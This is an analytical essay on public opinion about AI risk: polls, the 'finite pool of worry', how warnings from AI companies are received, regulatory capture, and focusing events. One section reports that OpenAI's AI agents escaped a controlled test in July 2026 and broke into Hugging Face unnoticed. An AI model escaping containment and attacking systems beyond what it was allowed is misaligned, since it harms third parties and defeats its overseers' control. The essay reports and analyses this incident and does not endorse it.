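The newcomers did not recoil from the warning, although they would be expected to if thoughts of death made people defensive. But people who avoid thinking about death probably don't attend a talk with that title. The audience was also unusual in that its median estimate before Soares spoke was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in 2023 to a similar question. There was no comparison group, so some people may have changed their answers only because they felt they were expected to. Soares was also one of the two researchers, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

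The event is also weak evidence about people's priorities. The share of the audience who agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence, from the Statement on AI Risk. As with AP-NORC's question about human control, people could agree without weighing AI against other priorities.

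### Having nothing to do about it

A threat may frighten people without moving them to act if they see nothing they can do. Kim Witte and Mike Allen pooled many studies of health warnings in 2000 and found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when the messages also told people how to protect themselves. Frightening messages without such advice tended to make people defensive. A smoker can quit, but someone afraid of superintelligence has no obvious equivalent. Trippenbach and colleagues report that their respondents saw technological change as something that happens to them.

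Individual helplessness doesn't explain this well, because individuals can't do much about inflation or a war either, and those issues often top the list of public priorities. But voters have a familiar remedy for those problems, which is to vote out the party in power. They lack one for AI, since about half of Americans trust neither party more than the other to handle it. Helplessness is therefore a more convincing explanation if it means that voters see no political remedy.

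Feeling powerless doesn't necessarily stop people from wanting the government to act. *Credible Threat*, a study of how people saw the coronavirus pandemic and climate change, found that those who felt more threatened were more in favour of public spending on research to reduce the risk. This held even after the researchers accounted for how effective people thought action would be. Americans' views on AI fit this pattern, as large majorities want the government to keep AI under control but few base their vote on the issue.

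### Limited worry or limited attention

AI competes with prices, healthcare and wars for people's concern. One theory is that people have a "finite pool of worry", so someone who becomes more worried about one threat must become less worried about another. The psychologist Elke Weber coined the phrase in 2006, according to *There’s been a shift in how we think about climate change*.

Grist (2010) describes some of the early evidence. When unemployment rose in a California county, fewer of its residents chose the environment as the most important policy issue. In another study, farmers in Argentina rated their worries, then saw a climate forecast, and afterward worried more about the weather and less about politics. Only the farmer study really tests the theory, because the Californians had to choose one issue. A person who switched from the environment to jobs might have been just as worried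 about the environment as before.

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a better test because it suddenly gave everyone a large new worry. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* that attention to climate change fell as attention to the virus rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. They reported the same pattern for terrorism in an earlier version of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*. They found little sign that concern about climate change had declined, and participants considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus.

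Some evidence points the other way. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites studies in which worry about the climate decreased during the pandemic or during armed conflicts. Leaf Van Boven and his colleagues also found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening, as CU Boulder (2020) reported. By that logic, a risk that drops out of the news should gradually become less frightening. Perhaps long-established worries, such as climate change, last through a year of neglect but newer ones do not, in which case worry about AI might fade more easily.

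On balance, the tests fit the idea of limited attention better than that of limited worry, and so do the polls on AI. If people could only worry about so much, high prices should have left them fairly calm about AI, and they are not. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent competition even between different worries about AI. In their first experiment, people who read headlines about extinction became slightly more likely to think that AI could also cause immediate harms. In the second, those who read them rated the impact of immediate harms a little lower, but this result did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

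### Why a low ranking can be reasonable

A voter could know everything the experts know and still rank AI well below prices as a priority. The explanations so far all attribute the low ranking instead to a failure to feel, notice or act on a danger.

One reason is that experts disagree. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer to the question that Kestin and Soares later adapted was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority gave very large numbers. Voters who hear one famous scientist predict doom and another call it nonsense cannot settle the matter themselves, and they may distrust the companies that give many of the warnings. Even people who work with AI have trouble making sense of it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines interviews with 57 AI professionals and an analysis of newspaper articles and social media posts.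 It describes four difficulties: keeping up with new information, explaining AI to colleagues and family, deciding who is responsible for its effects, and weighing competing goals. It is not irrational for someone with an unrelated job to put off forming a firm view.

Disagreement is not a good reason to ignore a danger, though. A passenger would not board a plane after hearing that engineers disagreed over whether it had a 5% or a 16% chance of crashing. The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He criticises the editors of *Nature*, who had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. But Price's argument is mainly about whether society should take a risk seriously,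 and it doesn't follow that every voter should put that risk first.

People also have good reason to be sceptical of predictions about technology. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years or so, but hospitals still employ many radiologists. A voter who has seen several such predictions fail might sensibly discount the next one. However, forecasters have also been too cautious. Kestin and Soares note that AI was good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had expected. Failed predictions are a reason to be uncertain about when dangerous AI will arrive, but they don't justify confidence that it won't.

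The strongest argument for a low ranking concerns what a vote can achieve. Suppose a voter wants to vote on the issue where her choice will do the most good. For each issue *j*, she could multiply the chance of harm *p*, the size of the loss *L*, the share of the risk that good policy would remove *r*, and the difference *d* between the candidates' chances of adopting that policy:

$$\text{Priority}_j = p_j \times L_j \times r_j \times d_j$$

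Suppose a voter is weighing high prices against the risk of extinction from AI. Prices are already high, so the probability *p* is 1, and she sets the loss at 1 as well. She thinks good policy would remove a fifth of the problem, and that one candidate is 30 percentage points more likely than the other to adopt it. Prices score 1 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. She puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% and considers it a thousand times worse than high prices. But she thinks good policy would remove only a tenth of the risk, and the candidates differ by only one point in how likely they are to adopt it. AI scores 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.05. So she votes on prices, even though she thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone. If one candidate made AI safety a central promise and the difference grew to 10 points, AI would score 0.5 and become her priority.

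Someone who cares a lot about future generations would object that extinction is far more than a thousand times worse than inflation. If it is a million times worse, AI comes first unless the candidates are almost identical on AI. The voter could reply that, by this reasoning, any sufficiently terrible scenario would decide her vote, however weak the evidence for it. Even if each voter behaves reasonably, voters could together keep AI off the agenda, because candidates have little reason to take different positions on it until voters rank it highly.

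A family that can't pay this month's rent has to deal with that first, and will still be able to worry about AI next year. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls this kind of deliberate comparison "rational prioritization" and distinguishes it from running out of capacity to worry. The argument for waiting is weaker if there is little time left to prevent a catastrophe, as some people in the industry believe.

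Some of the gap may come from how people label their worries. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries that most of the public sees AI as one of several forces making life more pressured and less stable, rather than as a problem in itself. A woman who expects AI to take her job may tell a pollster that the biggest problem is unemployment. But this can't explain the ranking of extinction risk, which doesn't fit under any of the usual headings.

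### Which explanations the data can separate

The pandemic studies measured worry and attention separately, so they can distinguish limited worry from limited attention. The polls on AI also give a rough idea of how much limited attention can explain. AI got under 0.5% in Gallup's open question and only 6% in The Argument's poll, where people saw it on a list. If AI ranked low mainly because people forgot about it, the list should have made a much bigger difference. The two polls differ in other ways, and seeing AI on a list once is not the same as seeing it in the news for months, but forgetting probably explains only part of the gap between worrying about AI and making it a priority.

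The remaining explanations are much harder to separate because they all lead to the same answer. A worried voter might see AI on the list and still choose prices because extinction feels unreal, because she thinks nobody can prevent it, or because she has weighed the two and decided her vote will do more about prices.

Researchers could test why people who worry about AI rank it low by describing two imaginary candidates to a large sample of voters and randomly varying whether the candidates disagree about AI. If people rank AI low because voting on it seems pointless, many more should make it a priority when the candidates disagree. If they rank it low because extinction feels unreal, the disagreement should matter much less. The experiment would not show whether these people are making a mistake, since that also depends on how likely extinction is and whether a government could prevent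 it. Pollsters could also learn a good deal just by asking people who fear extinction why they didn't choose AI.

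## How the public receives warnings from AI companies

When an AI company warns about its own technology, people have to judge the company as well as the claim. Most Americans suspect AI companies of wanting more power for themselves, yet most also want the government to do more to regulate AI, so distrust of the companies doesn't seem to have made them less worried about the technology. Politicians and commentators are more divided. Some argue that the companies have invented or inflated the danger. Others think it is real but don't want the companies to write the rules.

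### Arguing against one's own interest

Who gives a warning about AI matters a lot because listeners can't check the claim themselves. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about extinction rarely disagreed about present facts, but they did disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Voters can't look up the answer to either question, so they have to decide whom to trust.

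In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. They attributed an article on atomic submarines to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for some students and to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* for others. Articles from trusted sources changed more opinions at first, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later, apparently because students remembered the argument without connecting it to its source. Later researchers found that the difference faded only under some conditions. Under those conditions, a warning from a distrusted company could gain influence after people forget who gave it.

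Even an untrustworthy speaker can be persuasive if he argues against his own interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an interview with either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken proposed in 1978 that listeners suspect a speaker knows only one side of the matter, or knows better but won't say so. When he says the opposite of what they expected, both suspicions weaken, and listeners conclude that the facts forced him to say it.

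An AI executive who says his product might kill everyone appears to be arguing against his own interest. Such warnings can cost the industry money. Stocks slipped on the first trading morning after Dario Amodei called for slower development in September, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). But a warning gains credibility only if listeners think it is against the company's interest, and those who think the danger advertises the product's power will take it as a sales pitch.

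Probability theory shows how much this matters. Let *D* mean that the danger is real and *W* that the company warns about it. A listener should update her odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(D\mid W)}{P(\text{not } D\mid W)}=\frac{P(W\mid D)}{P(W\mid \text{not } D)}\times\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}$$

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a product is dangerous, and that a company would warn about a dangerous product 80% of the time. If she thinks it would warn about a harmless product only 10% of the time, a warning should raise her estimate to 47%. If she is more cynical and thinks it would warn about a harmless product 60% of the time as advertising, the warning should raise her estimate only to 13%. A warning should lower her estimate only if she thinks companies are more likely to warn about harmless products than about dangerous ones.

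The biologists who agreed to restrict their own experiments at Asilomar in 1975 were mostly academics with no products to sell, so their caution was harder to dismiss as advertising than AI companies' warnings are.

### What people think the companies want

CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 American adults in May why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities said the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities said they wanted to advance science and medicine and to make tasks simpler, so many people must have credited the companies with both selfish and generous motives. The pollsters did not ask why companies warn about AI, but someone who thinks a company wants power may well suspect the same motive when it asks for regulation.

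Two-thirds of the same sample doubted that government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately, but people can expect the government to regulate badly and still want more regulation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 68% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it had done too much.

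The public is probably more receptive to warnings from academics than from AI companies. In a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, about half of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, while Facebook ranked last among the organisations listed. But the survey is old, and trusting someone to build AI is different from believing their warnings about it.

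A better test would be to show a large sample the same warning, randomly attributed to a chief executive, an employee who has resigned, an academic or a politician. Participants would then rate how powerful and how dangerous they think AI is. If a warning from an executive works mainly as advertising, it should raise the ratings of power more than the ratings of danger. The research on self-interest suggests that the former employee would be more convincing than the executive, especially if participants learn that he gave up money to leave. A politician's effect would probably depend on the participant's party.

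### Criticism that repeats the sales pitch

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a promoter's claims. For example, a start-up announces that its software can read people's emotions, and a critic describes the terrible society that will follow, without checking whether the software works. The start-up gains a reputation for powerful technology, the critic gains an audience, and both neglect more ordinary problems, such as software that fails.

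Vinsel was mainly criticising academics and journalists. AI companies are an unusual fit for his description because they both promote and criticise their own technology. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report this as a sign of danger, but a potential customer could also read it as proof that Claude is highly capable.

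Suspecting criti-hype is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Outside experts could examine the claim about the attack, and they noted that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. That makes it less alarming than it sounds, but cryptographers took it seriously enough to form an emergency review group. The break-in at Hugging Face is also hard to dismiss as criti-hype, because the victim was another company. Vinsel's objection is most useful against predictions that nobody can test yet, such as Amodei's fear of a swarm that takes over the internet.

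### Rules that suit the companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials that should restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column in a conservative outlet, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never let a new major airline into the American market. On this view, AI companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that keep competitors out.

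In November 2025, Anthropic warned about a cyberattack that used AI. Yann LeCun, who was still at Meta, told Senator Chris Murphy on X that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him (Fortune, 2025). LeCun thought their aim was to restrict models that anyone can download. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, has made the same charge about Amodei's proposals. VandeHei and Allen quote his main argument, that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If an audit costs $10 million, for example, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million spends half.

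Companies can meet this objection by asking for rules that exempt small developers. But safety advocates have long worried about small models too, since people can download and customise them until few safeguards remain. A law that addresses this risk has to cover small models, which burdens start-ups in the way Sacks describes. A size exemption also doesn't help a start-up that hopes to grow past the limit.

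Townhall's columnist makes two further points that are harder to answer. The first is that Amodei wants the government to help rival companies discuss how fast each will move, which antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Sacks calls this a cartel. The second is that Amodei's September essay does not mention product liability, which would make companies pay for the harm they cause. The largest companies would pay the most because their products do the most harm, so their support for liability would be good evidence against the charge of regulatory capture.

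The columnist also objects to the evaluators. Amodei had named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as the kind of group that should have desks inside AI companies. Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Two of those investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also fund groups that campaign for AI safety. This is a conflict of interest, and a reason to let someone other than the companies choose and pay the evaluators. However, Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, seven years before Anthropic existed, so his concern can't have begun as a way to protect that investment. In November, Amodei proposed that government agencies or licensed independent organisations test the models, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

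Some of his other November proposals would hurt Anthropic itself. The government could block training or releases, and companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. A start-up with no advanced model would lose nothing from the wait. These proposals don't remove the suspicion that a coordinated slowdown would protect the leading companies' profits.

In an exchange on X, Amodei rejected the idea that the only choice is between no regulation and regulation that gives a few companies control of AI. He said Silicon Valley oversimplifies when it equates regulation with capture, and pointed out that many people elsewhere see regulation as a limit on corporate power. Whether a rule does limit a company depends on what it requires and who enforces it.

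People can believe the capture charge and still fear AI. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to provide the solution. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that Evan Greer, who runs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, says we can't trust anything "these self-interested billionaires" say but should believe them when they say their technology is dangerous. People usually treat a suspect's word in the same way, giving it more weight when he incriminates himself than when he defends himself. The comparison works only if the warning really is against the companies' interest, which Sacks disputes.

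### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics including Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. Such a distraction would benefit the companies, because nobody can sue them over a disaster that hasn't happened.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether readers are distracted in this way. They ran three experiments in February, May and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants respectively. All were American except for 1,500 British people in the second experiment. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New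 York Times* so that the three sets would differ only in subject.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. If the distraction charge were right, people who had read about extinction should have given lower ratings to immediate risks than people who had read nothing. The actual differences were as follows:

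| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they publicly recorded them before collecting the data. They adjusted the *p*-values upwards because, with so many tests, three or four would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance.

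Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction from what the critics predict. The exception, in the second experiment, narrowly missed the threshold but did not recur in the third. The headlines about extinction did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

These are good experiments, but they measured people's views right after they read a few headlines. Years of such coverage could have a different effect. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology without making them fully representative. Hoes was cautious about the conclusion, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks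 does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Critics can also reply that the distraction occurs in institutions. Even if a reader can worry about both extinction and biased software, a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence has less time for facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings don't establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

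*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from immediate harms. It finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown alongside discussion of existential risk. The count of news articles on both kinds of risk after ChatGPT is consistent with this finding. But attention to present harms might have grown even more without the talk of extinction. Researchers could test this by comparing how legislators and funders divided their time and money before and after a prominent warning, both in countries where it was widely covered and in similar countries where it got little coverage.

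### Building what they call dangerous

Many people first react to the warnings by asking why the companies don't just stop. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out in September that none of the companies calling for a slower pace had named a model it would delay, although they all control their own schedules.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and had moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and compliance. UA.News reports that smaller research continued, which would recover some of the lost time. The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, in an offering that raised $81.3 billion. Announcing the delay before the sale would have made more sense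 if the company had wanted to impress investors with its caution, but waiting also meant that it didn't test whether a delay would put them off.

*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that both companies now cite their own pauses when they ask for stricter rules. This is sensible, because people judge advice partly by whether the adviser follows it. In experiments published in 2016 by Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber, participants found a climate researcher less credible, and were less willing to follow his advice to save energy, if he used a lot of energy at home.

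An AI company's decision to keep building AI doesn't make its warnings false, just as a doctor who smokes is still right about cigarettes. The company isn't necessarily hypocritical either. Someone can vote for higher taxes without sending extra money to the government, because her own payment would achieve little unless others paid too. AI companies say they are in the same position, since a company that stopped alone would only fall behind. That argument justifies asking for a common rule, but it doesn't explain why a company must be among the fastest until the rule exists. It is also weaker for the leading company, which could slow down somewhat and still be ahead. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models altogether, so the charge of inconsistency also comes from inside the companies.

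### Words, proposals and witnesses

Companies that criticise themselves also influence how others discuss AI by supplying much of the vocabulary. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced models, and four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Legislators now use the word too, though it makes the technology sound like territory that someone will inevitably settle. "Pacing" is a gentler word than "stopping", and it has been central to the debate since Amodei used it in September.

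The companies also supply many of the proposals. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on November 30 that companies agree on limits to how much smarter than people an AI may become, and prove their safeguards before crossing each one. Opponents mostly argue about such plans instead of offering their own. Townhall's columnist spends much of his article on the access badges and laptops Amodei wants to give evaluators. This risks drawing attention away from ideas no company favours, such as strict liability or a permanent ban. Greer wants lawmakers to listen instead to independent experts and the communities that AI affects most.

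Some of the people who warn about AI come from the industry, because few others know what happens inside it. According to a Townhall column, Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew 165 million views, and within days Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency for AI. The columnist finds the attention suspicious. He notes that the first three accounts to spread the post belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs Tallinn's donations, and that 76% of a sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted it were foreign. The funding connection suggests that campaigners helped spread the post. The 76% figure means little without a comparable figure for other popular posts, since X has users all over the world.

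So far the companies have had more influence on the discussion than on the law. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement, only a voluntary agreement that the companies had signed at the White House.

### The "hoax" reply

In late July, after the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump said "We're looking at controls" and that the country had to be careful both about the technology and about falling behind China, according to *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026). But on September 14, two days after Amodei's essay, he wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He compared the warnings to those about climate change, and Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, according to *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump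 says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026).

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". In the persuasion experiments, arguing against one's own interest made a speaker more believable, but Trump treats it as a reason for suspicion. Vance similarly told an interviewer that the companies' begging for regulation seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Sacks, however, says the rules would make the big companies richer, and the same rules can't both enrich and bankrupt them. Both claims could be true if the companies expect weak rules that would enrich them, while strong rules would ruin them. That would be a reason to choose the rules carefully, but not evidence that the danger is fake.

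Johnson gave the word "hoax" a milder meaning when he said Trump was denying that everyone would be dead in ten years. Few people who warn about AI claim that this is certain. Evan Hubinger put the chance above 10% within a decade, and someone could agree with Johnson that most people will probably survive and still find that risk intolerable.

Trump and his allies have money at stake too. Jensen Huang, who agreed with Trump by phone that there was too much alarm, runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips to AI companies in a slowdown. Trump has spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Anyone who dismisses Amodei because he stands to gain has the same reason to dismiss Trump and his allies.

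Sacks has also argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured by a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors and the groups they fund, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Annenberg survey only partly supports this. If campaigns had created the distrust, one would expect it to be greatest among people who had heard most about AI. Adults under 30 fit that pattern, since they had heard more than older people and were also more pessimistic. But people who had never used AI had heard least about it, and 54% of them expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29% of heavy users. The harms that respondents most often expected were to privacy (69%), children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%), which people can worry about without hearing campaigns about human extinction.

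Trump's posts do not seem to have changed many Republicans' minds about regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In ABC's October poll, a month after the "hoax" posts, 54% said the federal government was not doing enough. The wording and samples differ, so the small drop may mean nothing. Perhaps Trump persuaded some Republicans that AI was not moving too fast, but they still thought the companies needed supervision.

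## How incidents and local disputes raise public attention

Americans' general opinion of AI changed little after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, as far as repeated polls can show. The largest shift in these polls was in opposition to local data centers, and it came before the public knew about OpenAI's part in the break-in. These results don't fit the expectation that one frightening incident will alarm the public, though researchers who study attention have mostly not claimed that incidents have this effect on their own.

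### Three accounts of how attention rises and falls

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in an essay about the environment. It has five stages:

1. A problem exists, and may already be serious, but it alarms only experts and interest groups.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
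4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored and some other issue reaches the second stage.
5. The issue gets only occasional attention, but organisations and laws that date from the period of enthusiasm remain.

Downs thought an issue was most likely to go through this cycle if it harmed only a minority, if its causes benefited a majority or a powerful few, and if it was too dull to hold an audience for long. Advanced AI fits the second condition well, but it doesn't seem too dull to hold an audience, judging by the number of films about machines that turn on people. Downs did not say how long each stage should last, which makes his account hard to test. For example, if interest in AI is still high in 2028, a defender of the cycle could say that the decline is yet to come.

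Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed the idea of the social amplification of risk in 1988 to explain why some events that do little physical damage cause enormous public reactions. Information about an event passes through "stations", such as scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, and each can strengthen or weaken it. People's reactions then have further effects, such as lost sales, new laws or distrust of similar technologies. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took apart a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated, but more than 100,000 queued for radiation checks, and people elsewhere in Brazil avoided the region's products.

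Slovic argued that an accident's effect depends on what it seems to reveal. A train crash that kills many people may cause little lasting alarm if everyone understands how it happened, whereas a small accident with a poorly understood technology can suggest that worse is coming. One objection to the theory of social amplification of risk is that "amplification" implies a correct level of alarm that society then distorts, and nobody knows the correct level for extinction from AI. Another is that hardly any outcome could prove the theory wrong, since it allows the people and institutions that relay a signal to either strengthen or weaken it.

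The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, visible incidents that draw public and political attention to a risk. In *After Disaster* (1997), he added that these events are fairly rare, cause harm or suggest greater harm to come, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. The timing matters because it gives officials and companies no chance to prepare their story. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil pollution law, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months of the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill off Alaska in March 1989. Birkland found that events are most likely to change policy where organised groups are ready to use them, as environmental groups were for an oil spill. He found no comparable lobby for hurricanes.

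### The Hugging Face break-in as a public event

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a controlled test at OpenAI and hacked into Hugging Face, and neither company knew at first what had happened, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. On August 26 the nonprofit METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

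The public therefore learned about the break-in in stages, and each gave editors a reason to return to the story. The employees' letter came out about a week after OpenAI admitted its part, and Dario Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown in his September essay. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on September 20, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for slower development. The true share is probably lower, since people tend to exaggerate how much news they follow. In 2009 the political scientist Markus Prior found that Americans' reports of watching network news overstated the audience about threefold.

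The break-in meets most of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden and unlike anything most people had heard of, and it suggested that a more capable group of agents could do much worse. But it produced no pictures like those of oil-covered seabirds, and the victim was a company that most Americans had probably never heard of. Groups had proposals ready, but Congress was less ready to act because the House of Representatives went into recess until November. The Oil Pollution Act took 17 months to become law, so the lack of a new AI law after four months is weak evidence that the break-in failed as a focusing event.

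The incident also fits Slovic's idea of an accident that matters for what it reveals, because the developer of a powerful technology had not noticed its own system attacking another company. Amodei and the employees who signed the letter strengthened that message, while President Trump tried to weaken it by calling fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. People who trust different messengers would likely react differently. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. However, the rise among liberals took place over three years, and most of it may have come before July.

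### What repeated polls show

To measure the effect of an incident, a pollster needs to have asked the same question before and after it. Few of the polls on AI meet this condition:

| Poll and question | Earlier result | Later result | Did OpenAI's part become public in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saad: technology could make my job obsolete (workers) | 20% (August 2025) | 27% (August 2026) | Yes |
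| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | Yes |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative effect on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September) | No, it was known before both |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: AI's effect on the country will be negative | 42% (February–March) | 39% (June–July) | No, it became known after both |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: oppose new data centers in my area | 49% (February–March) | 61% (June–July) | No, it became known after both |

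The Reuters/Ipsos figure of 39% was the highest since the series began in March, but the increase from August could easily be chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If the August poll had the same margin, the difference between them has a margin of about 4 points, which is more than the 3-point increase:

$$\sqrt{3^2+3^2}\approx 4.2$$

Both polls came after the break-in, so comparing them can only test the effect of what happened between them, including Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. The comparison could have missed an effect, because half of the respondents in September were unsure or gave no answer, and people who were already negative could have become more negative without changing the result.

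Quinnipiac's two polls make a better before-and-after comparison. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that opinion on AI's effect on daily life was "little changed" from March, despite the break-in and the September warnings. But people might be alarmed by agents that attack companies and still find AI helpful at work. The same September poll included a question more relevant to the break-in, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for that question, so we can't use it to tell whether the events in July changed opinion.

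The increase in workers' fears looks like stronger evidence. Saad's figures come from a survey between August 3 and 24, just after the break-in, and general gloom about the economy can't easily explain the increase, because other worries about work, such as layoffs and lower wages, had stayed largely stable over the year. But the previous survey was a year earlier, and workers were already becoming more afraid before July. LatestLY (2026) reports that in a different Gallup survey in February, 18% of workers thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025.

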